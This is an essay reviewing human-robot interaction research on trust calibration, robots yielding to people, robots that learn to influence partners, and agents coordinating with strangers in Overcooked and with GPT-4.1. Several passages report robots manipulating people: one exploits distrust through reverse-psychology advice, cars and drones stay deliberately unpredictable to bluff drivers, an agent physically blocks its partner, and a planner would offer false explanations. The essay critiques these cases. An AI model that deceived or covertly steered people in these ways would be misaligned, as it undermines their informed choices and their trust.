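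A robot whose score ignores trust can also learn to manipulate people. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that scans buildings for threats and advises a person on whether to put on heavy protective gear. The simulated person tends to do the opposite of the advice when trust is low. A robot that maximised only the mission score learned to exploit this by recommending the opposite of the action it aimed to bring about. A reward for gaining trust, weighted towards the start of the mission, corrected the behaviour with little loss of performance. Giving trust some weight can therefore prevent manipulation, even though trust is a poor sole objective.

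### When people trust robots too much

People may keep trusting a robot after seeing it fail. The Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which an "Emergency Guide Robot" led 42 volunteers to a meeting room before engineers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke. Some had just watched the robot enter the wrong room and drive in circles, but they all followed it to a back exit instead of leaving through the marked door they had come in by. When the robot made obvious errors during the emergency, people began to question it, but some still followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

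The engineers had expected the opposite, because people in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency had stopped trusting a robot that made mistakes. The engineers suspect that the robot looked like an authority to people under time pressure. If so, the result may not apply to someone calmly clearing a table.

In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), Manor, Cohen and colleagues found excessive trust in a much calmer setting. They had 80 students search for cubes outdoors with a robot dog, which a hidden researcher controlled. The dog was either good or bad at finding useful cubes, and it either followed the students around and did a "happy dance" when they succeeded, or ignored them. It then advised them on nine visual puzzles and got five wrong.

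Students with the attentive but incompetent dog trusted it about as much as students with a competent one, and followed its wrong answers about as often. The effect was clear in the trust questionnaire but only borderline in the puzzles. The result is still a warning for designers of robots that give way, because deferring to people may also win trust that has little to do with how well the robot works.

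Siding with a robot is not always a mistake. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video of a home robot telling its user to take medicine at 4 p.m., when the user remembered 5 p.m. Of the 166 who chose one of those times, 68 per cent went with the robot, including some who suspected a fault. The researchers call this a tendency to overtrust. But a stored schedule is often more reliable than memory, and the viewers faced no consequences if they chose the wrong time.

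*Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (2017) describes a University of Hertfordshire study in which people's behavior is harder to defend. They rated a faulty robot as less trustworthy than one that worked properly, yet more than half of them followed its odd requests, such as pouring orange juice over a plant. People's ratings of a robot can therefore be a poor guide to whether they will go along with it. The 3.94 out of 5 in the arm experiment calls for the same caution because it came from a questionnaire.

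### Matching trust to what the robot can do

Recent work mostly aims for trust that fits the robot's abilities. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, separate trust, which is a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the robot. They borrow three tests from earlier research on automation:

- Calibration is whether a person's trust matches what the robot can do.
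- Resolution is whether trust changes with ability, so that a robot that grasps objects 90 per cent of the time earns more than one that manages 60.
- Specificity is whether trust applies to the right function. A robot that grasps well may still be unsafe at handing things over.

Chen and colleagues measure trust as a single number, which they acknowledge cannot show how trust differs between tasks. Someone might sensibly trust the robot with bottles but not with glasses. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest structured first sessions in which people see the limits of a robot's abilities before they use it unsupervised. These sessions would teach people the same lesson as the deliberately dropped bottles, but with their knowledge.

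A robot can also show people what it is about to do. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), Belsare, Karimi and colleagues had 25 people steer a robot arm that blended their joystick commands with its own. Some versions told people, on a screen or aloud, which object the robot had guessed they wanted. With this feedback, the robot's guess matched the person's assigned goal more of the time and changed less often.

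Of the four kinds of feedback, only a single box drawn around the robot's best guess raised trust significantly, and it did so on only one of the two tasks. When the table was cluttered, trust rose from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7. Showing the robot's confidence in every possible object brought no consistent further benefit. Even without raising trust, a display like this could help the person whose arm is drifting towards the wrong bottle correct it before it gets close.

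Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose aiming for enough trust for the job. A robot might build trust, dampen it when the robot's abilities no longer suit the task, or hand over more control so that the person needs to trust it less. In their example, a robot surveying a building comes across a civilian who needs help to evacuate. The robot should pass the decision about how to respond to a human teammate, because Webb and Hunt consider value judgements a human responsibility.

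Nobody has yet tested their proposed framework as a whole. There is some evidence from outside robotics for handing over control. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, an image classifier asked people for help at moments chosen to calibrate their trust. Better self-assessment by the machine reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

### Does giving way respect the person's choice?

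The best argument for the penalty is that it makes a person's choice count even when the designers think it is wrong. The robot gives up a point because someone keeps pushing left, and they don't have to explain why. A robot has no attitude of respect, so it seems fair to judge it by what happens to the person's choice. There is also good reason to limit the penalty. A user may steer towards a grip that will drop the bottle, or stack something heavy on something fragile. A considerate human helper would resist a little before letting that happen.

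The strongest objection to it is that someone else sets C, and the person can neither see nor change it. A refusal that makes the robot give way when the right bottle is worth 11 has no effect when it is worth 15. This matters most to people who depend on a robotic arm every day. In interviews for *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (2024), people with motor impairments said they always wanted to be in control of robotic aids. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) cites a study in which users could set how the arm combined their commands with its own. They chose settings that performed worse than the best one, even after trying the best one. They may have misjudged the settings, but they may also have valued control for its own sake, which a task score does not measure.

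Giving way to preserve trust is harder to defend as respect, because the reason disappears whenever overriding the person wouldn't damage trust. Someone who trusts the robot too much, for example, won't object to being overridden, so a robot designed only to maintain trust would have no reason to give way to them. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, showed that a robot can pursue its own objective more efficiently by exploiting people's assumption that it acts rationally. Bhat (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, found that when a robot began with a well-informed guess about people's values, adapting to each individual did not seem to improve trust or performance. In that case, a designer who cared only about trust and performance would have little reason to make the robot keep adapting to each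 person.

The penalty works better because it counts a refusal whether or not trust is at risk. But it still treats the choice of bottle and the choice of grip the same way. Which bottle to drink from is the person's own business, so the robot could object once and then comply, whatever the scores. A penalty makes more sense for the grip, because the person presumably doesn't want the bottle to fall either.

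The robot would have to know which kind of choice it was facing, and it can learn no more about a person's reasons from a push on the joystick than from a push on the table. It could find out by telling the person that the left bottle is too heavy for its arm and asking whether they still want it.

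## What happens when people learn from the robot and respond to its influence?

Someone who sees a robot fail may work around the failure without copying the robot's plan. In one experiment, a robot planned for this kind of learning and failed on purpose in the first round to prompt it. It scored much better with its partners than a robot that assumed people would learn everything at once. But people also learn a robot's habits. When a simulated car tried to slow drivers down, they gave way at first but later found ways past it. The robots that kept their influence were harder to predict, so their behavior is harder to defend as ordinary teamwork.

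### Learning one limit at a time

In the table-carrying model, a person either switches to HERB's plan or keeps their own. Many jobs allow responses between these two. If a robot knocks a bin off the table while reaching for a bottle, its partner will probably move the bin next time, without adopting the robot's plan or learning whether it can lift a heavier bottle.

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) models a person learning from a robot as a repeated game. In each round, the robot picks a row of a payoff table, the person responds by picking a column, and both receive the same payoff. The robot has the true table, but the person has a mistaken version and picks whichever column looks best in it. After the robot plays a row, the person has a fixed probability of learning all the true payoffs in that row and otherwise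 learns nothing.

The paper uses α for this probability, which describes how readily someone learns a fact about the robot. This is different from adaptability in the earlier model, which is how readily someone gives up a plan.

In the example task, a person and a robot clear a table. The person can put two cups in a blue bin, move the bins, and empty the bottles, which start full of water. The robot can idle, take the nearer of two bottles, or try to take both. It has two limits that the person does not know about. It has no information about where a green bin is, so when it reaches for a bottle, it may push that bin into the blue one and knock the blue one off the table, along with any cups in it. It also cannot lift the far bottle while it is full, because the weight at arm's length overloads its motors and the software then stops the robot.

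The payoff is the number of objects that end up in the bins:

| Robot's action | Person clears the cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Take the near bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Try to take both | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The model assumes that the person starts out only clearing the cups, since they have seen no reason to move a bin or empty a bottle.

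### Why the robot fails first

Suppose the person has a 0.9 chance of learning from each round and the team plays three rounds. If the robot tries to take both bottles every time, it scores 0 in the first round. By the second, there is a 0.9 probability that the person has learned to empty the bottle, so the expected score is 0.9 × 4, or 3.6. By the third, the person has had two rounds to learn from, so the probability is 0.99 and the expected score is 3.96. The expected total is 7.56.

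Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long the team will work together. These are the expected totals if the robot repeats one action throughout:

| Rounds | Idle | Near bottle | Both bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.78 | 7.56 |

The robot should stay out of the way if there are only one or two rounds, but if there are three, it should attempt the lift that will fail. This lesson loses points at the start but gains them in every round after the person has learned it, so it is most valuable early on. Nikolaidis and colleagues prove more generally that if the robot can tell what the person has learned, it should never stop playing the best row they know in order to teach them another.

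That result also makes planning fast, because computation grows only in proportion to the number of robot actions times the number of rounds. Planning is much slower when the robot cannot tell whether the person understood, because it must then record, for each action, whether it has never tried it, has tried it without knowing if the person understood, or has seen the person respond correctly. Three actions give 27 combinations, and ten give 59,049.

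Now take a robot whose software assumes that one demonstration can teach the whole table. It starts with the near bottle, because that earns 1 point instead of 0 and, under this assumption, teaches the same lesson. It then tries both bottles in rounds two and three. Under the same assumption, its expected total is 1 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 8.56 points.

But a person who saw the bin fall has learned only to move the bin, so the second round scores 0, and no one has a reason to empty the bottle until the third. The true expected total is 1 + 0 + 3.6, or 4.6. The robot would have done better by idling for all three rounds.

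The advantage of failing first also depends on people learning quickly. If the chance of learning fell below about 0.63, then over three rounds idling would beat trying both bottles.

### The table-clearing experiment

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested both robots with 60 people from a university campus, who each cleared the table three times. For half of the participants, the robot had to judge from their actions what they had learned. For the other half, an experimenter asked them after each round what they would do if the robot repeated its action, and entered the answer into the software.

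The robot that expected people to learn one row at a time scored 42 per cent more than the other robot when it had to judge for itself, and 52 per cent more when the experimenter supplied the answers. The overall difference was statistically significant.

People's actions in the first two rounds explain the gap. Of ten people whose robot had started with the near bottle, six did not empty the far bottle in round two. They had never seen the robot fail to lift it. When the robot had tried both bottles from the start, 73 per cent of people had learned to empty the far one by round two, and everyone had by round three.

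That 73 per cent is lower than the 90 per cent assumed in the model, but still high enough to make the plan worthwhile. The model was also wrong about how some people would start. Three of the 11 participants in this group emptied the bottle in the first round because they had time, not because they suspected a problem.

The losing robot was easy to beat because it relied on an assumption that the task was bound to prove wrong. Nikolaidis and colleagues also ran simulations with thousands of random payoff tables, and the one-row-at-a-time plan performed better across a wide range of game lengths. Its advantage shrank in long games because the simulated people eventually learned the true payoffs anyway. But they learned one row at a time, as that plan assumed, so the simulations are better evidence about the mathematics than about how real people behave.

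The table-clearing robot failed on purpose only in the sense that it chose an action it expected to fail. The failure itself was genuine, because its arm could not lift a full bottle. The robot therefore gave people true evidence about its ability, though only by failing at part of the task, whereas the trust-planning robot described earlier would mislead them by dropping bottles it could easily carry.

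### Giving orders and giving reasons

Speaking would lose the team fewer points. If the robot asked its partner to move the bin and empty the far bottle, and the partner did so, the team would score 4 in every round, or 12 in all.

The table-carrying task provides some evidence on what a robot should say. When HERB gave a spoken command, everyone changed direction. When it instead tried to explain itself by saying "I think I know the best way of doing the task", Nikolaidis and colleagues found that 79 per cent switched, compared with 60 per cent for a silent robot that could only push, a difference that could be due to chance. They also could not show that trust in the explaining robot stayed within half a point of trust in the silent one.

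A follow-up study tested "I know the best way of doing the task", in case "I think" had made the robot sound unsure. Although 90 per cent switched, the improvement over 79 per cent was again not significant. People still doubted the robot. Several took the sentence as a report of what HERB believed, and one concluded that "the robot was wrong, which made me not trust it".

Neither of the robot's sentences gave a reason, so this result does not show that people don't want reasons. A robot that says it knows best is asking for trust without telling the listener anything about doors or sensors. Nikolaidis and colleagues contrast their result with a 2015 driving study, in which messages about what the car was doing, such as braking, led to poor driving, while messages about the cause, such as an obstacle ahead, improved it. Drivers could see the obstacle for themselves. Nikolaidis and colleagues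 suggest that HERB might do better by saying that its forward camera cannot see the door, or by letting people watch it miss the exit once, which was the table-clearing robot's method.

The planner uses earlier participants' behaviour to estimate how likely the explanation is to make a stubborn person more flexible, and it gives the explanation when that would raise the expected score. The calculation does not take into account whether the explanation is true. It was true in this experiment, by the designers' scoring, but the same planner would also use a false explanation if a designer added one to the list of things the robot can say and people responded to it.

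### Learning how a partner changes

In these models, the designers specify in advance what a person might learn or how they might respond. In other work, the robot learns this from many encounters with the same partner.

*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) assumes that a partner's strategy stays fixed during one encounter and may change before the next. The robot never sees the strategy, so a neural network uses the record of the last encounter to produce a short list of numbers that represents the partner's next strategy. A second network uses those numbers to predict what the robot will experience, and its prediction errors are used to train both networks. The robot's policy takes the numbers as an input.

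The training adds up rewards over many encounters, so the robot can gain from actions that change its partner's later strategy. In one simulation, a robot chases a hidden target on a circle. The target moves clockwise if the robot finishes inside the circle and counter-clockwise if it finishes outside. A robot trained on one encounter at a time learns to hit the target precisely, but one trained across encounters learns to influence the target's movement without being given a separate reward for doing so. It misses slightly, alternating between inside and outside the circle, to keep the target close to where the robot starts.

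The same method did well at air hockey against another robot, which always aimed away from where its last shot had been blocked. The learning robot blocked 91 per cent of the last 100 shots, compared with 44 per cent for a standard learning method. The learning robot earned a bonus for blocks on the left and drew 41 per cent of shots to that side, compared with the third it would have faced if shots had been spread evenly across left, middle and right.

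The robot's strategy for influencing its opponent did not carry over to people. It had learned to block with the edge of its paddle, which failed when a person's shots were less exact. The only version that faced a human opponent was trained without influence. It stopped 29 of 40 shots against a single expert.

*RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) makes the approach robust enough to work with people by training the robot with several kinds of simulated partner. When the robot meets a new partner, it keeps the behaviours it has already learned, updates only its model of how this partner responds, and picks the learned behaviour with the highest predicted reward.

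In a test of the new method, 18 people each built 35 towers from four coloured blocks. The robot pushed the blocks nearer to the person or further away, and scored points when the finished tower matched an order given only to the robot. It could succeed by working out, for example, that a person put the nearest block on top. The robot's scores settled at a higher level with the new method than with an earlier one, even for people who built in a way the robot had never encountered in training.

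However, the researchers assigned each participant a building rule to make sure that participants differed, so the robot had no preferences to overcome. The study shows that a robot can discover and use a person's rule, which is easier than changing the mind of someone who wants a different tower.

A robot can also learn to steer people from recordings of people working with each other. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used a cooking game in which two players make and deliver soup. Their recordings contained no examples of successful influence on the new tasks, but the software could combine pieces of different games. For example, in one game a player puts a plate on the counter, and in another a player stops what they were doing to pick up a nearby plate. From these, the software could infer that putting a plate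 beside someone may get them to serve the soup.

Some tactics are less gentle. If tomatoes are worth more points, the robot can stand between its partner and the onions until the partner gives up on them. It can then stop blocking, because the partner now avoids the onions anyway.

### When people learn the robot's habits

A person who can learn a robot's limits can also learn how it tries to influence them. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022), people shared a simulated road with an autonomous car that tried to slow them down. Using a common method from game theory, the car treated each encounter as a game in which it moved first. It predicted the driver's best reply to each possible move and chose the move whose predicted reply best served its goal. For example, it would predict that cutting in front of a driver would make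 them brake.

Forty-five people chose online whether to yield or pass, and ten drove in a laboratory with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout. By the end, the online group passed the car significantly more often than at the start, and the laboratory drivers got significantly further along the road. The online group showed no significant increase at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded to begin with. The laboratory drivers had first practised without the car until they reached expert-level scores, so their progress probably reflects what they learned about the car more than better driving in general.

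The car's software could not predict this because it modeled people as responding to a given move the same way every time. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) instead models two layers of change. A driver has a current strategy, such as cautious or aggressive, which shifts after each encounter. The pattern of those shifts can also change. For example, someone may become more cautious the first few times a car cuts in, but later respond to the same move by speeding up. The new car keeps probabilities over both the driver's strategy and the pattern of shifts, and uses them to plan its moves as a partially observable decision process.

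Twenty people drove alongside this car and two others, meeting each one 60 times. The second car used the older game-theory method, and the third added random variation to that method. All three slowed people down at first, but only the new car still did at the end. Participants rated it the hardest to predict and said it made them change their driving the most. Its advantage seems to have come from being unpredictable in ways that mattered to the driver, since random variation was not enough to preserve the influence.

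A simpler design aims at unpredictability directly. It adds a bonus to the robot's score:

total score = task score + λ × (the person's uncertainty about the robot's objective)

The number λ sets the weight given to the uncertainty. A drone built this way switched at random between a bold style, backing off only when a person came very close, and a timid one. Eleven people walked across its path 25 times and across a predictable drone's path another 25 times. They gave way to the unpredictable drone more often, so it spent less time backing up. People also seemed to insist on going first more often as they got used to the predictable drone, but that trend was not statistically significant. The evidence that influence fades therefore comes mainly from the cars.

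Neither of these studies reports how much people trusted the robots. The 2026 driving experiment by Mun and colleagues did, and people gave its deliberately unpredictable car a low trust rating. Designers who use unpredictability to maintain a robot's influence may therefore reduce the trust that a team depends on.

The drone's influence fades because it works only while the person has a poor mental model of the drone. The table-clearing robot makes the person's model more accurate, so they go on emptying the bottle because they now understand why. A robot like the drone cannot have a shared mental model with its partner, because its score goes up when the partner cannot tell what the robot is trying to do.

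### Is this manipulation?

Suppose someone says which way they want to turn the table, and the robot gets them to turn it the other way. One objection is that this is manipulation, even if the result is good. The researchers' own language seems to invite this objection. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022) asks which actions a robot should choose to "exploit the human's latent dynamics", and the 2022 driving paper proposes that robots may "mislead" people about their aims to keep influencing them.

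"Exploit" is partly engineering jargon for making use of a regularity. The formal definition of influence is more of a problem because it leaves out the person's interests. For Sagheb and colleagues, a robot's policy is influential if it raises the robot's own expected reward and the person behaves differently from how they otherwise would. Showing someone that a robot arm cannot lift a full bottle and bluffing a driver into braking both count as influence.

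The usual defense of robots that influence people is that good teammates lead. In his thesis, *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis argues that robots increasingly have information that people lack, so they should consider how good a person's decisions are and guide the person towards better ones. He calls this an equal-partners model, in contrast to one in which the person leads and the robot follows. The model has much in its favor, since a good colleague who saw that the table was about to jam in the doorway would tell you, even if you preferred to carry it that way.

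A human colleague who takes the lead can be wrong about what matters, and you can tell them so. You might say that your shoulder hurts, and they would reconsider which plan is better. A person can get HERB to switch plans by refusing to move, but cannot change the scores that made HERB resist, so the two are equal only in a limited sense.

Much therefore depends on whose measure of success the robot uses. The experiments differ widely:

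| Task | What raised the robot's score | What people were trying to do |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing a table | More objects in the bins | Get more objects in the bins |
| Building towers | A block order known only to the robot | Build by an assigned rule |
| Crossing a drone's path | The drone crossing quickly | Fetch blocks from across the room |
| Driving | The person going slower | Make progress along the road |

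In the first row, the robot and the person disagree only about facts. Once people understood the robot's limits, they chose the better action for themselves, by a measure they had already accepted. The reply about good teammates fits this case well, but it hardly fits the last row, where the driver and the car were opponents, since a driver who got safely past the car raised their own score and lowered the car's.

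The cooking game falls in between. Hong and colleagues describe people as behaving "suboptimally", but they created the new tasks by changing the rewards, for example by doubling the value of soups that contain only tomatoes. Someone who treats all soups as equal is playing badly only because the rewards changed. Whether the robot is correcting a mistake or imposing a preference depends on whether the person knows about the change and would care about it.

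The person's chance to object also matters. The tower builders had little chance because nobody told them that the robot's score favoured a particular tower. It probably made no difference to them, but the same method would work on someone who did mind, and that person would not find out what they had to object to. The drivers could object by passing the car, and more and more of them did. The researchers measured this as fading influence, but the drivers were learning how to refuse, which is harder when the car stays unpredictable.

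A robot's influence is most worrying when it depends on the person not knowing about it. One practical test is to ask what would happen if the robot announced what it was doing. The table-clearing robot would lose nothing by explaining that it cannot lift a full bottle, and would avoid a failed round. The tower robot could name the tower it scores highest, and people could build it straight away or say no. The unpredictable drone would lose its advantage if it explained when it was going to back off.

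The hardest case for this test is Xie and colleagues' motivating example, a driver speeding towards a construction site. The workers' safety surely counts for more than the driver's wish to get home, so a car might be justified in slowing the driver down against their will. But it would not need to confuse the driver to do so. Speed limits also override what drivers want, but they are posted on signs and set by a public authority that drivers can challenge, whereas in the experiments the researchers simply wrote the car's reward function.

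Nobody has yet asked the people a robot influences whether it should be trying to influence them. The 2025 survey asked drivers whether the car was predictable and whether it had made them change what they did, but not whether they thought it should have been trying to slow them down.

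## Can learned agents adapt to people they have never met?

Some learned agents can adapt to strangers, up to a point. Researchers have trained agents that score well with strangers in the cooking game Overcooked, and people describe the best of them as adaptive. Fewer studies have checked whether an agent can predict a stranger's behavior, and hardly any have followed both partners as they adjust to each other. One 2026 study that did so found that people changed how they wrote to suit a language model, but the model adapted little in return. Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks on a screen.

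HERB's designers gave it two modes for turning a table. A learned agent is a program that instead works out its policy by trial and error, so it has only the joint strategies it came across in training. Zero-shot coordination means working with a new partner without practicing together first.

Scoring well with a stranger, predicting what the stranger will do and adjusting as the stranger adjusts are separate achievements, and most experiments test only the first. Suppose an agent and a person have to carry onions around a ring-shaped corridor. The team may score well only because the person steps aside every time. The agent may correctly predict that the person will go clockwise and still walk into them. Or it may give way just as the person does, which is how HERB and some of its partners got stuck at the table.

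### Why practising with copies fails

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version of Overcooked that became the standard test. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, which earns both of them 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still or use whatever is in front of them.

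Self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself, has produced programs that beat experts at Go and other competitive games, where an opponent's mistakes only help the program. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a program chooses a move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, it chooses the option that gives the team 8 points if its partner plays perfectly, but the partner does something else and the team gets 1.

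Self-play also leaves an agent with habits that people may not share. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, two cooks walk around a central counter. Either direction works if both take it, but they block each other if they go opposite ways. Once two copies of an agent have settled on clockwise, neither gains by switching alone, so the agent never learns what to do when someone comes towards it. Carroll and colleagues saw such agents collide with people repeatedly until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the agent used only the top pot and waited for the person to collect soup from it while the person was filling the bottom one.

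The researchers call these observations speculative because they watched the games without counting the collisions. But they also measured how well each agent would have predicted people's moves if it had assumed that people play as it does, and the self-play agents predicted them poorly.

### Imitated, varied and generated partners

The early remedies all changed who the agent practised with. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a neural network to copy the players' moves. They then trained an agent with this imitation as its partner. Sixty people each played with one of three agents, and those who played with this agent scored significantly higher than those who played with either of the others. The agent did better than both in three kitchens and roughly matched the better one in the other two.

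The gap was smaller than in simulation, probably because the people adapted. In the most cramped kitchen, for instance, a self-play agent always carried soup out by the same route, even when someone was standing in the way. People learned to keep that route clear, which raised the agent's score even though the agent had not adjusted. The imitation could not learn this because its responses stayed the same however long the game went on, so an agent that practises with it cannot learn that people change their behaviour during a game.

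Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used a varied group of trained agents as practice partners instead of an imitation of a human. They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random starting point, so that the group would learn a range of conventions. They saved each agent at the beginning, middle and end of training, which gave 96 partners of varying skill. They then trained a new agent to do as well as possible with all of them, a method they named Fictitious Co-Play (FCP).

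Practicing with beginners, the earlier versions of its training partners, helped the FCP agent work with a partner that had never been trained. Their team delivered an average of 8.6 soups per game, compared with 1.0 when the researchers left those earlier versions out of the agent's practice. In a study of 114 people, each of whom played 20 one-minute games, teams with the FCP agent delivered more soups than teams with any of the other agents, including one trained with imitations of people. Participants also preferred the FCP agent, though its advantage over the imitation-trained agent was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.047). One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me".

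Strouse and colleagues trained the new agent for one-way adaptation. They kept its 96 partners fixed during training so that it would learn to adapt to them instead of relying on them to adapt to it.

Training partners that differ only in their random starting points make soup in different ways, but they all try to earn the same points. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. Tomato soup took many extra moves there, so the training partners all made onion soup. When the Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) agent met someone who cooked only with tomatoes, it spoiled their soups. The paper proposed adding training partners with different preferences, even ones that lower the score.

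Adding partners one at a time becomes impractical when there are many possible strategies. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used neural networks to generate partners instead. One network compresses a recorded game into a short list of numbers representing the player's style, and another produces moves in that style. Changing the numbers creates a new partner, so the agent can practise with a different one in every game. With a few recordings of real people, the researchers can also choose numbers that produce partners with similar styles.

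Eighty people played with the agents in two of the hardest kitchens. In the harder one, where the cooks could make onion or tomato soup, teams scored 88 with an agent trained with generated partners and 64 with one trained with the original group. The version steered towards human play beat the best older method by 60 per cent in one kitchen and 43 per cent in the other.

But a generator learns only from its training data. One crowd never used tomatoes, so the partners generated from it didn't either. In the harder kitchen, the best older method was training with imitations of people, which Strouse and colleagues had found worse than training with their crowd. Human recordings seem to become more useful as the number of reasonable strategies grows.

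### Many kitchens and one partner

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues had wondered whether self-play might work better if a single agent had to cope with any kitchen. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, found that it does. If S(a, b, m) is the expected score when agents a and b cook in kitchen m, the two approaches differ in what they average over:

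- Varied partners: maximise the average of S(agent, partner, m) over many partners, in one kitchen m.
- Varied kitchens: maximise the average of S(agent, copy of the agent, m) over many kitchens m.

A simpler game shows how the second approach can help with strangers even though the agent still trains only with itself. Two players on a grid score points by standing on different green squares. Self-play agents may settle on "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner who learned the reverse. If the squares move before every game, agents can't rely on such a habit, but "take the square the other player isn't heading for" always works. Agents trained this way scored 0.931 with separately trained partners on a layout none of them had practised, where perfect play would have scored about 0.955.

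Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ different Overcooked kitchens. They tested agents in 100 kitchens that none had seen, with partners they had not trained with. FCP agents scored zero in all 100, as did agents trained by Efficient End-to-End Training (E3T), the strongest method for a single kitchen. Jha and colleagues suggest that agents that practise in one kitchen learn sequences such as "go to the third square from the left", which are useless when the pots are in different places.

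Eighty people then played in two of the standard kitchens. The agent from many kitchens had never trained in either, while the FCP and E3T agents had trained in the one they were tested in. The agent from many kitchens still scored significantly higher than FCP, but lower than E3T. People still rated it the most adaptive and the least frustrating of the agents, and it bumped into them least often.

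The researchers suspect that the agent's willingness to adapt lowered its score when people chose a poor strategy. HERB would have the same fault if it only followed its partner. E3T may have scored higher because it concentrated on the soup. Which agent is the better partner depends on whether we judge by the score or by people's opinions. The score may be misleading because, according to Liang and colleagues, people make up for a weak partner by doing the work themselves.

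Adding variety can lower an agent's scores, at least when the amount of training is fixed. When Jha and colleagues combined varied kitchens with E3T's partly random partner, the average score in the five standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They think learning from both kinds of variety may require a larger network and more training. Extra training in one kitchen improved the agent's score there but made it worse in new ones.

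### Working out a partner during play

Even an agent that has trained with many kinds of partner has to work out which kind it is working with. The older solution was to give the agent a list of partner types, which someone has to supply, and have it update the probability of each, as the robot that held a box for refinishing did. E3T instead trains a second network to predict the partner's next actions from what they have done so far. Other agents learn to summarise a partner in a few numbers, as Liang and colleagues' generator does, and use those numbers to choose their actions.

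Jha and colleagues gave their agent a memory, a part of the network that carries information from one step to the next. In the green-square game, an agent without a memory did not reach a positive score in 300 million steps, while one with a memory reached the maximum. Both could see the whole grid, so the memory probably helped most by tracking what the partner had been doing.

This memory resets at the end of each game, so although the agent may work out in the first half-minute that someone prefers to go clockwise, it will have to work that out again in the next game. People remember for longer, and those who had seen HERB give way at the table expected it to give way in the hallway. An agent that starts afresh every time can't allow for expectations people formed in earlier encounters.

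It is also hard to tell adjustment from coincidence. One of Liang and colleagues' participants began leaving onions on the counter to save trips, noticed the agent doing the same, and concluded that it had learned from them. It may have, or it might have started doing so anyway, because passing onions over the counter is a good strategy in that kitchen. A better test would be to have people switch strategy at a set moment, measure how soon the agent follows, and compare the result with games in which nobody switches. None of these Overcooked studies did this.

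Designers can also help the person predict the agent. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) adds arrows to the game's display to show where the agent will probably go next. The person then does the adapting, which people usually do better than agents.

### Language models as teammates

A language model can already talk to strangers when it starts a task, but it still has to build common ground with them, meaning knowledge that both partners have and know they both have. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) measures this with a puzzle adapted from research on human pairs.

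A Helper sees an arrangement of four patterned tiles. A Worker has 24 tiles, many of them alike, and has to recreate the arrangement from the Helper's typed instructions. Each pair does a practice puzzle and then four more that use the same tiles in new arrangements. Human pairs typically get quicker at tasks like this because they agree on short names, such as "the spiral" for "the pink one with the spiral".

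Forty people each did the puzzles with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, half of them as Helper and half as Worker. In half the pairs, the Helper received a picture of the Worker's progress. These pairs got significantly more puzzles exactly right than the others, but neither group improved significantly from one puzzle to the next.

The messages help explain why:

- People shortened their descriptions. The model went on writing "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" long after it was clear which piece it meant.
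- As Worker, the model referred to tiles by the numbers its software used, such as "ID 10". People picked up these numbers and used them, although this meant remembering them or asking for a list.
- One person told the model to rotate a tile by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the model placed the same tile without rotating it, and the person had to repeat the correction.
- A human Worker asked "is that right?" The model replied that it couldn't see their progress and moved on to the next step.

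When two people can no longer see each other's work, they usually compensate by asking and confirming more. These person-model pairs asked for and offered fewer clarifications without the shared picture than with it. Poelitz and colleagues suggest that people tried less because the model often ignored their questions or forgot their corrections.

Adaptation did occur, but it was mostly one-sided. The study had no human pairs for comparison, only expectations drawn from earlier research, much of it on spoken conversation. With ten people in each combination of role and view, it could also have missed a modest improvement over four puzzles. The researchers limit their conclusions to GPT-4.1, and newer models may well keep track of a rotated tile. The test remains useful because it tracks both partners over several rounds, so it can show whether a newer model adapts or just solves more puzzles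 at the first attempt.

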